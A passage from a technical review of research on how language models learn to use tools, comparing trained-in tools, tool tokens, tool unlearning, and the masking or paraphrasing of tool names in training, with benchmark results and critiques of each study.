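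After training on all the data, including multispectral tools, the main model solved 60% of multispectral tasks at the first attempt, far above the 10.9% achieved without having seen those tools. The difference can't be attributed entirely to seeing the tools, because the main model also had about ten times as many training examples and its test tasks seem to have been easier (the untuned model solved 16% of them). Still, passing a test with new first words does not guarantee that a training method will work well with unseen tools.

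### Tools built into commercial models

Companies sometimes deliberately train a model on a particular tool. Developers normally supply a schema for each tool, but for Claude's text editor they supply only a version label and the name `str_replace_based_edit_tool`. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* says that the schema is "built into Claude's model and can't be modified". Including the tool still adds 745 or 974 input tokens, depending on the model, so Claude probably also receives some text about the tool.

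Anthropic describes the schemas of five tools as "trained-in": memory, bash (which runs shell commands), the text editor, and the tools for controlling a computer or a browser. It recommends them over custom equivalents because it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly these schemas. We can't tell from this how much the training helps.

A memorised schema does little harm if the same company controls both the tool and the model. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic renamed its editor tool and removed the undo command in a version released for Claude 4. The company tells programmers to match the tool version to the model.

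OpenAI took a similar approach with coding tools. According to its *Using GPT-5.1*, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 on specific tools, including `apply_patch`, which creates, changes and deletes files. Programmers can switch it on without writing a description. In OpenAI's testing, the named tool reduced the rate of failed patches by 35%, but the absolute improvement is unclear without the original failure rate. The call also uses free text instead of JSON, the structured format that most tools use, so the improvement could come from the training, the format or both. In its guide to the later GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI calls updating to its versions of the tools "a major lever" for performance.

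Built-in tools also let outside testers use a tool they know was in the training data, which they can rarely do. A tester could define an ordinary tool that does the same job as Claude's editor but has new command names, and compare how well the model uses each. A stricter test would keep the familiar name but change what a command does, then count how often the model uses the command as if it still worked the old way.

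### Training on many formats and agent programs

Most programmers use a coding model through an agent program, which supplies the model's tools and runs its calls. These programs use different formats for schemas and calls, so a model trained on one format may do badly in another program even if the tools are the same.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on many formats to prevent this. The developers increased the number of templates, the text patterns in which tools and calls appear, while keeping the amount of data and the training method fixed. Scores rose on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that variety in training helps. But the result concerns the format of the calls, so it doesn't show that the model became better at using unfamiliar tools.

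The report also tests how well the model follows the formats of several coding environments. The model's scores ranged from 83.0% to 98.0% and averaged 92.7%. A high score could mean that the model can follow any format it is given, or that it had already trained on something similar.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, began to worry about the same problem while training its M2 model. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), one of the company's developers writes that the same model can seem brilliant in one agent framework and useless in another. The team first expected that adding more tools would be enough to make the model generalise. It later came to think that the model needed to handle unpredictable changes in its surroundings, such as unexpected results from a tool.

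For the next version, M2.1, MiniMax noted that SWE-bench usually tests a model in only one agent program, so a model can score well and still perform poorly in others. MiniMax trained M2.5 with a system for reinforcement learning in any agent program, described in *Forge* (2026). These accounts explain the company's choices, but Qwen's comparison is better evidence that variety works, because it varies the number of formats separately from other factors.

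### Which tools are unseen?

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can't tell which tools are unseen. Zheng and colleagues wrote their tools from scratch, but weather lookups and currency converters are common examples in tool-use tutorials and datasets. A model that handles a renamed `get_weather` correctly may be relying on the description or recognising a familiar type of tool.

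Outsiders usually can't test a commercial model as it was before its tool-use training, so they can't tell whether a dependence on tool names comes from that training or from pretraining.

Testers can partly avoid the problem by inventing a tool with an arbitrary rule that appears only in its schema, such as a required code that changes with each test. A model that reliably supplies the right code must be using the schema, whatever it trained on. Testers should keep such rules private until the test is over, because a published test can end up in the training data of later models.

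## Models trained to store a tool catalogue in their weights

Anthropic and OpenAI build a handful of tools into their models. Some researchers have tried to train models to memorise whole catalogues, in one case of about 47,000 tools, so that a model can choose a tool without seeing a list of what is available.

Storing a tool catalogue in the weights mainly saves space in the prompt. One industrial catalogue, described below, has 23 tools, and their schemas take up about 2,200 tokens. At that rate, 47,000 schemas would add about 4.5 million tokens to every query. Developers usually avoid this by having a retriever pick a few candidates, but if the retriever misses the right tool, the model isn't given it.

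### One new token for each tool

A language model picks its next token by comparing its internal state, *h*, with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. *ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds one vector for each tool. If *W* holds the word vectors and *V* the tool vectors, the next-token probabilities are softmax([*W*; *V*]·*h*), where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model therefore chooses between words and tools in the same step. Training changes only *V*. When the model produces a tool's token, the software shows it a few worked calls to that tool, and the model follows their pattern to fill in the arguments.

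Hao and colleagues tested this with 234 tools, each of which looks up one kind of fact in the Wikidata database, such as the winner of a competition. Their LLaMA model's prompt could fit descriptions of at most 60 tools, so listing the tools there failed with larger toolsets. ToolkenGPT could use all 234, but it was much less accurate when trained on synthetic data. On a test with 30 tools, its accuracy was 95% after training on 40 real examples per tool and 52% after training on 40 synthetic ones.

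Training examples can also teach a model things that are not clear from a tool's name. In a simulated household, the action `SIT` means "sit on", and the simulator does not allow sitting on a desk. Models that worked from a prompt chose the desk, presumably because the task said "sit at desk", while ToolkenGPT had learned to choose a chair. ToolkenGPT completed 68% of 50 household tasks, compared with 38% for the best alternative.

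### ToolGen step by step

ToolkenGPT leaves the original model unchanged. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ToolGen*, instead retrain all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the ToolBench catalogue. The 46,985 new tokens increase its vocabulary by more than a third. Training has four steps:

1. Each tool gets a token, whose vector starts as the average of the vectors for its name.
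2. The model reads each tool's description and learns to produce its token. Training lowers −log *p*(token|description), in eight passes through the catalogue.
3. The model reads queries and learns to produce the token of a suitable tool. Training lowers −log *p*(token|query), in one pass through about 200,000 pairs.
4. The model trains on complete tasks. It writes a plan and produces a tool token, the software supplies that tool's documentation, and the model writes the arguments.

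ToolGen therefore memorises which tool to choose, but it can still use the documentation to call it. For the ticket tool from the map sandbox, it would have to memorise that questions about adult prices need that tool's token. It could then get the requirement that `mode` be 1 from the documentation.

The table gives the percentage of queries for which a correct tool ranked first in a search across all domains. The retriever is the one Qin and colleagues released.

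| Queries | Retriever | ToolGen | ToolGen without step 2 | ToolGen without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 72.3 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 10.2 |
| Several tools, same category | 64.5 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 5.5 |
| Several tools, same collection | 52.0 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 3.0 |

Leaving out the descriptions lowered performance by less than four points, but the model was nearly useless without the queries. Its success depends mostly on learned links between the wording of queries and particular tools. The labels don't need to mean anything, since the model still ranked a correct tool first for 83.2% of the one-tool queries when Wang and colleagues replaced the tokens with plain numbers.

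Better retrieval only slightly improved results on whole tasks. ToolGen solved 53.3% of them, compared with 51.6% for a Llama 3 model with ordinary tool-use training and the retriever. The instructions in this test were new, but every tool that ToolGen could call had its own trained token.

A newer design is clearly faster when the catalogue is large. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds training in the opposite direction, from token to description, followed by RL. With 200 to 500 tools, the model handled 9.3 instructions a minute, compared with 2.1 to 5.1 for a model that had to read all the schemas. With fewer than about 100 tools, reading the schemas was faster.

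### Finding a tool without knowing what it does

In *ToolSense*, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) ask whether models trained like ToolGen learn anything about their tools beyond which queries each one matches. They argue that the standard tests can hide gaps in this knowledge in two ways. First, ToolBench queries are long and closely paraphrase the tools' documentation, so a model can succeed by matching words. Second, the software usually restricts the output to valid tools, so the model only has to rank those tools and can score well even if it could not produce the right token without that restriction.

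ToolSense takes any tool catalogue and generates three tests from it. For ToolBench, these were:

- 500 short queries of the kind people actually type, such as "Find me streaming options for Stranger Things". A third of them fit one tool, a third fit two or three, and a third fit four or more.
- 496 multiple-choice questions about what a tool does, with four options each.
- 500 yes/no questions about a property of a tool.

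The multiple-choice and yes/no questions identify the tool only by its token, so the model being tested has to answer from memory. A language model writes all the questions, and a second one checks them. A filter also rejects short queries that contain the name of a correct tool. Three people answered 100 items from each test and agreed almost perfectly on the factual questions and fairly well on the short queries.

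The table shows results for one model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, at different stages of training. It gives the percentage of queries for which at least one right tool was among the top 50 candidates, and the percentage of factual questions that the model answered correctly.

| Method | ToolBench queries | Short queries | Multiple choice | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, descriptions only | 47.0 | 37.8 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
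| Gemma, descriptions then ToolBench queries | 95.7 | 43.8 | 31.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, descriptions then short queries | 86.6 | 87.8 | 26.0 | 46.6 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 47.0 | 55.6 | – | – |
| Guessing | – | – | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Training on ToolBench queries doubled the model's score for finding tools on similar queries but barely improved it on short ones, and the model lost most of what it could say about its tools. Hathidara and colleagues compare the result to a lookup table. Training on short queries raised the score on new short queries to 87.8%, but the model's answers to factual questions about the tools got even worse and were close to guesswork.

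Query style may explain only part of the gap between 95.7% and 43.8%. The short queries draw on the entire catalogue, whereas the ToolBench training queries may cover only part of it, so some failures could involve tools that had a description but no query in training. Retraining on short queries doesn't show whether this happened, because the new training data included queries for all of the roughly 47,000 tools.

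Low scores on the factual questions may also have another cause, since training a model only to answer queries with tool tokens might make it worse at answering questions in general. ToolSense takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the wording of the answer doesn't matter, but the model still has to understand the question. Asking the same questions with the tool's description in the prompt would be a simple control.

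Models don't always lose this knowledge when they train on queries. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered 72.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after that training, down from 74.0%. It scored only 54.2% on the yes/no questions, however, so the two factual tests don't measure quite the same thing. It found a right tool for 57.0% of the short queries, about the same as the OpenAI embedding model. Its training had also included producing descriptions from tokens and telling similar tools apart. With the same extra exercises, Gemma kept more knowledge when it trained with LoRA (41.7%) than when all its weights changed (29.8%).

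Across 14 models, those that scored higher on multiple-choice questions after learning the tool descriptions also did better on short queries later (a correlation of 0.79). This might be because knowing the tools helps a model find them, but the comparison mixes different base models, and a stronger one would probably do better on both tests.

Hathidara and colleagues measure how much a model depends on restricted output by dividing its accuracy without the restriction by its accuracy with it. A result near 1 means the restriction makes little difference. On short queries, a Gemma model with one token per tool scored 0.75. An otherwise identical model that wrote two tokens, one for the service and one for the function, scored 0.33. This matters for agents that write without the restriction, because they may produce tokens for tools that don't exist. Without it, 7% of ToolGen's choices were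 not real tools.

ToolBench's tools are public, so their descriptions may have been in the base models' pretraining data. As a check, the researchers trained Gemma on the descriptions of 8,283 tools from a private business catalogue. It answered about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing, so training on descriptions teaches a model new facts about tools.

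### Planning without descriptions

ToolGen still reads a tool's documentation after choosing it. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* tests whether a model can work without any documentation. The catalogue has 23 tools for monitoring and maintaining industrial equipment. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the full catalogue to write training examples. Two small models were trained on about 1,700 of these examples, with prompts that left out the schemas. They had to answer each query with a plan that had the right tools, arguments and order of steps. Leaving out the catalogue shortened the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128.

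The table gives the results on 30 new scenarios. The F1 score compares the tools in each plan with those in a reference plan, and Gemini rated each plan from 1 to 5.

| Model | Catalogue in prompt | F1 for tools | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, untuned | Yes | 0.47 | 2.88 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, untuned | No | 0.00 | 1.88 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, fine-tuned | No | 0.64 | 3.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | No | 0.61 | 3.78 |

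None of the test tools were new, because the method assumes a fixed catalogue. The study shows that small models can memorise 23 tools well enough to plan new tasks with them, but it doesn't test whether they generalise to other tools.

The comparison also doesn't show that remembering schemas works better than reading them, because the baseline is an untuned model, while the fine-tuned models also learned the plan format and common sequences of steps. A fairer test, which the researchers suggest for future work, would give a fine-tuned model the catalogue to read as well. The results also vary between runs. A second Gemma model with the same settings got a rating of 3.88, so the differences between the fine-tuned models mean little.

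As with ToolGen, the examples of use seem to have contributed most. A Gemma model trained only on facts about the tools was rated 2.59, while one trained only on queries and plans was rated 3.90. The set of facts was less than half the size of the set of queries and plans, which may account for some of the difference.

Both models lost general ability. On 100 multiple-choice questions unrelated to the tools, Gemma's score fell from 84 to 67 and Qwen's from 75 to 46. These losses are much larger than those *FinToolSyn* found after fine-tuning on financial tools. A company that uses such a model only for planning might accept the drop, but the model would be a poor choice for an assistant that also has to answer ordinary questions.

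### Choosing from descriptions with a frozen model

A model that calls tools through tokens can't call a tool that has no token, so a tool labelled "unseen" may still have appeared in training. The TInR model wrote completely correct calls for 74.1% of test instructions with seen tools and 57.2% of those with unseen ones. But its first training phase covered the documentation of every tool in the set, and Xu and colleagues generated artificial instructions for tools that had none. The model had probably memorised the "unseen" tools too.

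Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Tools*, describe a way to add a tool using only its name and description, without training on it. They keep a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model frozen and train three small networks that use its internal states. The first determines, before each new token, whether to call a tool. The second turns the query and the partial answer into a vector, and the third turns each tool's name and description into another. The software picks the tool whose vector has the largest dot product with the query's vector.

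To test this, Wu and colleagues built a set of questions with 1,836 tools, each of which looks up one kind of fact. The training data covered 999 of them, and the other 837 appeared only in the test. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose the right tool.

| Method | Seen tools | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| ToolkenGPT | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Chain-of-Tools | 35.1 | 10.4 |

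ToolkenGPT scored zero on the unseen tools because it had no trained vectors for them. Chain-of-Tools chose the right tool 10.4% of the time, far above the chance rate of about one in 1,800, and had the right tool among its top five choices 33.7% of the time. It still chose wrongly for about 955 of the 1,066 questions that needed an unseen tool.

The researchers also counted how often each method chose each of the 999 seen tools instead of the correct unseen one. ToolkenGPT's errors were concentrated on a small group of tools, while Chain-of-Tools' errors were spread more evenly. Wu and colleagues conclude that Chain-of-Tools learns to distinguish tools instead of memorising them. The more even spread suggests that it isn't strongly biased towards a few tools. But its accuracy on unseen tools was less than a third of its accuracy on seen ones, so it may still depend on having trained with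 a tool. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar dependence in ToolBench's retriever, which also uses tool descriptions.

### Adding, changing and withdrawing tools

The work needed to keep a catalogue up to date depends on what the model has memorised. The entries in this table follow from how each design works.

| Design | New tool | Changed parameters | Withdrawn tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolkenGPT | Train one vector | Replace the worked examples | Delete the vector |
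| ToolGen | Add a token and train further | Update the documentation | Block the token |
| Planning without descriptions | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain, or reject plans that use it |
| Chain-of-Tools | Add a description | Replace the worked examples | Delete the description |

Further training on new tools can make a model forget the old ones. Xu and colleagues split their TInR test into two sets of tasks and trained a model on one set after the other, mixing 50 examples from the first set into the later training to limit forgetting. Accuracy on the second set rose from 15.5% to about 60%, while accuracy on the first fell only from 60.6% to 58.3%. This is encouraging, but it covers a single update, and a catalogue that changes every week would need many.

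The TInR model retained 95% of its accuracy when GPT-5 rewrote names and descriptions in the test set. The model identifies tools by token, so a new tool name doesn't affect its choice, and it can read the new parameter names before it writes the call. A tool that keeps its token but does a different job would be harder to handle, because the model chooses the token before it sees the new documentation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes may require more training.

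Withdrawing a tool is simple if the software can block its token, but harder if the model writes tool names as ordinary text, because the old name stays in the weights and the model may still use it. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, propose training the model to forget such tools, for example an insecure interface to patient records or an outdated version of a programming library. They argue that deleting the tool from the prompt isn't enough, since models sometimes ignore the toolset they receive.

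ToolDelete aims to remove what a model has learned about a tool while preserving its skill with other tools and its general abilities. Let *g*(*f*, *t*) be the knowledge that model *f* has of tool *t*, *f*₀ the model before tool training, and *f*′ the model after unlearning. Removal requires *g*(*f*₀, *t*) − *g*(*f*′, *t*) to be at least zero on average, so the model should have no more knowledge of a withdrawn tool than it had before tool training, though it can keep anything it learned in pretraining.

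ToolDelete collects the answers that *f*₀ gives to queries for the withdrawn tool and trains the current model to give similar answers. It also trains on examples of the remaining tools. To restore general abilities, it adjusts the weights in the direction that separates *f*₀ from a randomly initialised model. Cheng and Amiri report that this takes 74.8% less training time than retraining from scratch. To check that the model has lost the skill and not just the training examples, they have GPT-4 write new and varied queries for the withdrawn tool.

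Blocking calls to an insecure tool in the software that would run them is safer than unlearning the tool, because the block works whatever the model remembers. Unlearning is more useful for preventing wasted calls and outdated code. However, a model that has learned to answer ticket-price questions as if it had no tool might keep doing so when a replacement ticket tool is available. Kovalenko and Redchych's model similarly refused requests it had the tools to handle. A developer should therefore test the unlearned model with the replacement in the toolset.

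## Hiding or varying tool names during training

Developers who want a model to handle new tools can make tool names useless to memorise, which is the opposite of what ToolGen does. They can replace the names with random strings during training, or vary the names while keeping their meaning. Both methods change only the training data, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

### Function masking step by step

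Lin and colleagues call the first approach function masking and used it to train their Hammer models. For each training example, the software makes four changes:

1. It gives every tool in the toolset a random string as its name.
2. It gives every parameter a random string as its name.
3. It replaces each default value with a random one and states the new default in the parameter's description.
4. It rewrites the correct call to use the new names.

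The query, the parameter types and the rest of each description stay the same. For the ticket tool from the map sandbox, the result could look like this:

| Part of the example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `get_adult_cost_by_name` | `qT7vLx2mRb` |
| End of the description | Requires mode=1 | Requires Zk41uPe=1 |
| First parameter | `name`: string, no description | `hW9cYd`: string, no description |
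| Second parameter | `mode`: integer, verification code | `Zk41uPe`: integer, verification code |
| Correct call | `{"tool": "get_adult_cost_by_name", "args": {"name": "bighkttn", "mode": 1}}` | `{"tool": "qT7vLx2mRb", "args": {"hW9cYd": "bighkttn", "Zk41uPe": 1}}` |

The ticket tool has no default values. If a weather tool's city parameter defaulted to London, the third step would put in another value, so the model couldn't simply learn that the default is London. (The masked prompt that Lin and colleagues print still lists defaults such as London in a field of their own, so it is unclear how strictly they applied this step.)

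The example also shows that names inside descriptions should be replaced, which the four steps leave out. The tool's description mentions `mode`, so if the software renamed only the parameter itself, the description would refer to a parameter that no longer exists.

### Why memorised names no longer lower the loss

Suppose the software draws each masked name from *N* possible strings. A model that ignores the toolset can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all the strings. Each name then has probability 1/*N*, so the SFT loss on it is −log(1/*N*) = log *N*. For strings of ten letters and digits, *N* is 62¹⁰ and the loss is about 41. The next table compares this strategy with two others for a toolset of five tools.

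| Strategy | Loss with fixed names | Loss with masked names |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the name from training | About 0 | At least 41 on average |
| Copy any name from the toolset | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Find the right tool by its description and copy its name | About 0 | About 0 |

When tool names are masked during training, recalling a memorised name gives a much higher loss than copying one of the listed names at random. To bring the loss close to zero, the model has to identify the right tool from the rest of its schema. The same applies to RL, because a call to a remembered name fails and earns less reward.

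Replacing tool names with random strings works only if every training example uses new strings. If each tool kept the same string throughout training, the model could memorise that string instead of the name. ToolGen's model did something similar when it learned to find tools labelled with plain numbers.

Masking leaves other details to memorise. A model could still link "adult ticket" in the query to a familiar phrase in the ticket tool's description, or learn the tool's usual verification code and discount factor. A developer who wants the model to read these details has to vary them too.

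### What the Hammer experiments show

To test masking by itself, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B for one pass through the Seal-Tools training data and masked a different share of the examples in each run. When they masked a large share, the model improved more slowly on Seal-Tools' own test set but did better on API-Bank, a benchmark it hadn't trained on.

We would expect this result if masking prevents a shortcut that works only on the training tools. The slower learning may not matter much, because training lasted only one pass and a longer run might close the gap. However, the experiment covers only one small model, one training set and one outside benchmark.

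The comparison with xLAM is more striking. Lin and colleagues used their own method to train the DeepSeek base models that xLAM was built on. The table gives F1 scores for choosing the function and filling in its arguments.

| Benchmark | xLAM-7B | Hammer training, 7B | xLAM-1.3B | Hammer training, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, known API | 80.69 | 75.18 | 83.70 | 77.22 |
| API-Bank, API to be found | 64.24 | 60.04 | 64.32 | 65.97 |
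| Tool-Alpaca | 58.96 | 62.95 | 50.58 | 57.68 |
| Seal-Tools | 76.87 | 93.20 | 80.43 | 88.98 |
| NexusRaven | 57.50 | 83.35 | 54.80 | 64.68 |
| **Average** | **67.65** | **74.94** | **66.77** | **70.91** |

Hammer training raised the average score by 7.3 points at 7 billion parameters and 4.1 points at 1.3 billion. But the larger Hammer model's entire gain comes from Seal-Tools and NexusRaven, the two benchmarks on which xLAM-7B did unusually badly. Its other three scores average 66.1, compared with 68.0 for xLAM-7B. It also scores lower than xLAM-7B on both parts of API-Bank, where scores improved in the masking experiment.

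### How much of the gain comes from masking?

Besides masking names, Lin and colleagues added 7,500 examples with no suitable tool to xLAM's public dataset of 60,000 examples. They also say the xLAM series was trained with LoRA and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. To isolate the effect of masking, they would have needed to train one more DeepSeek model on the same 67,500 examples with the real names.

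The 7,500 extra examples probably don't explain the higher scores. Lin and colleagues found that adding such examples makes a model better at declining to call functions but worse at calling them, so if anything, the extra examples should have lowered the F1 scores.

A greater tendency to call tools may explain part of the gain. On the Berkeley leaderboard's prompts that have a suitable function, the larger DeepSeek model with Hammer training made a call every time, while xLAM-7B did so 80.5% of the time. When no function fitted, it correctly made no call in 67.1% of cases, compared with 79.8% for xLAM-7B. A model that made more calls might therefore beat xLAM-7B on NexusRaven and Seal-Tools without using tool descriptions any better.

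Other leaderboard results are more consistent with a benefit from masking, which should help most when the model has to choose between tools. The larger model beat xLAM-7B by 6.3 points in both categories that offer several functions, but by only 0.8 and 2.9 points in the two that offer just one. This pattern is weak evidence, though, because at 1.3 billion parameters the gains in the categories with several functions were below two points.

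### Examples with no suitable tool

Lin and colleagues added the 7,500 examples because fine-tuning on ordinary function calls made their models more likely to call a function when none fitted. They made each one by taking an example from the training set, removing the correct function from the toolset and changing the correct output to an empty list. For instance, a question about ticket prices might appear with all the map tools except the ticket tool.

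To find a good share of no-tool examples, they fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on 10,000 examples several times, varying the share each time. Overall accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard was highest at about 10%, and the final dataset has 11%. They warn that the best share may differ for other models and datasets.

The untuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct correctly declined only 22.9% of the leaderboard's requests that had no suitable function, compared with 72.2% for the Hammer model built on it. The improvement for the 7-billion-parameter model was smaller, from 61.3% to 72.9%. These figures reflect all of the training, not just the examples with no suitable function.

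Kovalenko and Redchych had less success with a similar method, and their model improved only after training on near misses. The results may differ because of which tools remain after the right one is removed. In the prompt that Lin and colleagues print, all four tools concern weather or air quality, so removing the right one leaves three near misses. If the remaining tools were unrelated to the query, the model could learn simply to decline whenever the tools and the query shared no words.

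### A small gain for a model that checks calls

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ToolPRM*, directly compare training with and without masking, but for a different kind of model, a process reward model, which judges each step of an answer. As a tool-calling model writes several possible calls, ToolPRM scores the choice of function and each parameter with its value. The software then drops the low-scoring calls and continues with the rest.

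Part of ToolPRM's training data had masked names. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Hammer2.1-1.5B on the Berkeley leaderboard when ToolPRM guides it.

| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hammer2.1-1.5B alone | 82.79 |
| With ToolPRM, trained without masking | 84.90 |
| With ToolPRM, trained with masking | 85.61 |

Masking added 0.71 points, about a quarter of ToolPRM's total benefit. Each of the four categories gained between 0.3 and 1.0 points, which in three of them probably amounted to one or two questions out of 200. Masking also made the dataset four to five times larger. If the version without masking used the smaller dataset, the extra data could explain some of the gain.

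A small gain is not surprising on this test because most of the leaderboard's functions have sensible names, so a model that relies on names can do well. The test doesn't measure whether masking helps when names are strange or misleading. The comparison also leaves open how masking would affect the model that writes the calls.

### A much larger effect when the tools change

In *AdaReasoner*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on tools whose definitions had changed. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, to use visual tools that locate objects, draw paths and insert pieces into a picture. In the varied version of the training, they replaced the names of tools and parameters with random strings, so `GetWeather` might become `Func_X7a2`. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the descriptions without changing their meaning.

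The SFT stage used only jigsaw puzzles, while the RL stage also included planning tasks, such as finding a route past obstacles. The test tools did the same jobs as the training tools but had completely different definitions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Planning | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 45.7 |
| SFT with fixed definitions | 29.4 | 83.5 |
| SFT with varied definitions | 30.4 | 77.9 |
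| SFT and RL, both with fixed definitions | 28.0 | 59.2 |
| SFT with varied definitions, RL with fixed ones | 47.3 | 90.6 |
| SFT and RL, both with varied definitions | 78.9 | 83.5 |

Training on planning tasks with fixed tool definitions gave no benefit when the tools were given new definitions. Varying the definitions in both SFT and RL raised the planning score by 51 points. On the jigsaw task, RL reduced the score from 83.5% to 59.2% after ordinary SFT, but the same RL improved the score to 90.6% after SFT with varied definitions. This suggests that RL can strengthen a dependence on fixed definitions.

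This is the strongest evidence here that varying tool definitions can help a model generalise to new ones, because the models with and without variation otherwise had the same training. We can't tell how much of the benefit came from random names, because the researchers always reworded the descriptions too.

Varying tool definitions did not always help. Varying them only in the SFT stage made almost no difference to planning and lowered the jigsaw score by 5.6 points. Extending the variation to the RL stage also lowered the jigsaw score by about seven points. Like the masking-ratio experiment, these results suggest that varied definitions can make a familiar task harder to learn.

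### Perturbation-augmented fine-tuning

Lv and colleagues vary names without hiding their meaning, and combine this with examples of things going wrong. They call the method perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT) and write its training data as

*D*ₚₐ꜀ₜ = (1 − *α*) *D*꜀ₗₑₐₙ ∪ *α* · *G*(*D*꜀ₗₑₐₙ)

Here *D*꜀ₗₑₐₙ is the original set of successful runs, *G* is the procedure that alters them, and *α* is the share of altered examples, normally 0.3. For the map sandbox's 6,050 training examples, this means about 4,235 originals and 1,815 altered ones. *G* makes three kinds of change:

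- **Feedback from tools:** a tool responds that a value is out of date or that the model should use another tool, and the example shows the model correcting its call.
- **Unsolvable tasks:** a necessary tool fails, no other tool can replace it, and the example ends with the model declining.
- **Names and descriptions:** another model rewrites tool names and documentation with synonyms or adds small bits of noise.

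Only the training data differs from ordinary SFT. The table gives results after 800 steps. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of accuracy lost (100 minus the percentage retained). The ticket trap is the description trap for the adult ticket tool.

| Training | Loss in the ticket trap | Loss in the medical domain | Unsolvable tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
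| Ordinary SFT | 50.4 | 28.0 | 0.2 |
| PAFT, all three changes | 4.1 | 9.8 | 99.6 |
| Feedback from tools only | 30.1 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Unsolvable tasks only | 38.9 | 31.7 | 99.2 |
| Names and descriptions only | 14.9 | 10.6 | 2.1 |

Lv and colleagues probably mislabelled their medical results as the test with a reversed order of calls. The figures for the untuned model and for ordinary SFT at all four checkpoints match the paper's separate results for the medical domain, not those for the reversed order. It is therefore unclear whether PAFT helps when the order of calls changes.

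Rewriting names and descriptions accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary SFT in the ticket trap and nearly all of it in the medical domain, where every tool has a new name. This supports the idea that ordinary SFT did worse there largely because its training data used only one name for each tool.

The other two changes also helped in the trap, even though they don't change the tool definitions. The examples with feedback reduced the loss to about the level of the untuned model. Learning to recover from errors doesn't fully explain this, because the old ticket tool returns a value in the trap, not an error. Perhaps these examples, some of which include an instruction to switch to another tool, also make the model less likely to call the same tool every time.

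### Similarities between training and test

Lv and colleagues say that they generated the altered training data without knowledge of the variations in the test, but both sets contain similar kinds of synonyms and small edits to tool names, messages that redirect the model to another tool, and fatal errors. The 99.6% on unsolvable tasks therefore shows mainly that the model learned a response it had practised.

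The ticket trap is a harder test of generalisation because none of the changes described gives a familiar name to a tool with a different job. But the name of the correct new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, is a synonym of the old name, and the model had practised calling tools under synonyms during training. The test would be stricter if the new tool had a random name.

The results also leave it unclear whether PAFT reduces accuracy on the original tools. The paper's table gives each model's test accuracy only relative to its accuracy on the original tools, and doesn't give the latter. After 200 steps, the PAFT model did 28.6% better in the ticket trap than with the original tools, probably because it still did poorly with the original tools.

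The choice of 30% is not precise either. The loss in the trap was 6.9% with 20% altered examples, 4.1% with 30% and 5.3% with 40%. With 880 test queries, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not report whether the model declines tasks it could solve, which is a real risk after training on examples that end in a refusal.

### When names contain information the model needs

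The main objection to masking is that names are often useful. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with the word "func" and a number, then tested three agents. The agents did worse on every dataset. The drop was slight on one, but they failed badly on two others. The paper concludes that tool names should come from the vocabulary of the tools' field.

That experiment hid names when the model was in use, whereas masking hides them only in training. A model trained with masking is still given the real names in use and can apply what it learned about them in pretraining. The Hammer models did well on several benchmarks with ordinary names, so masking evidently doesn't prevent a model from handling such names.

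Poor descriptions cause a more serious problem during training. In a schema that Lv and colleagues print, the distance tool takes four numbers called `start_lat`, `start_lon`, `end_lat` and `end_lon`, none of which has a description. Once the software has masked these names, the schema no longer shows which number is a latitude and which a longitude. The model can only guess from the order of the parameters which of the 24 possible assignments is correct, so the example teaches it to guess or to memorise the order.

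As in a renaming test, developers can fix this by completing the descriptions before they mask the names. For `start_lat`, "latitude of the first point" is enough. They can then give a sample of masked schemas to a person or a capable model and ask for the correct call. If neither can produce it, the fine-tuned model can't learn to produce it by reading the schema.

### Choosing how much to mask

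Full masking is suitable when the training data has complete tool descriptions and the model will be used with tools whose names are unpredictable. Partial masking is better in three situations.

First, some tools may lack good descriptions, and nobody may have time to write them. In that case, the software can mask only identifiers whose descriptions contain the same information as the names. For example, it could mask `get_adult_cost_by_name` and leave `start_lat` unmasked.

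Second, the model may mostly use the tools it was trained on, with their names unchanged. Including some unmasked examples lets it learn those tools faster, while the masked ones give it practice with new names.

Third, the tools the model will use may have clear names but little documentation, as is common in a company's internal software. The model then needs training in combining clues from the name and the description, which full masking does not provide.

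With partial masking, a model could learn to call a familiar name whenever it appears in the toolset and read the descriptions only when it doesn't. Such a model would have a low loss on both masked and unmasked examples and pass most tests with renamed tools, but it would fail when a familiar name belongs to a tool that now does something else. PAFT kept the original names in most of its training examples, so its results in the ticket trap suggest that this problem isn't inevitable.

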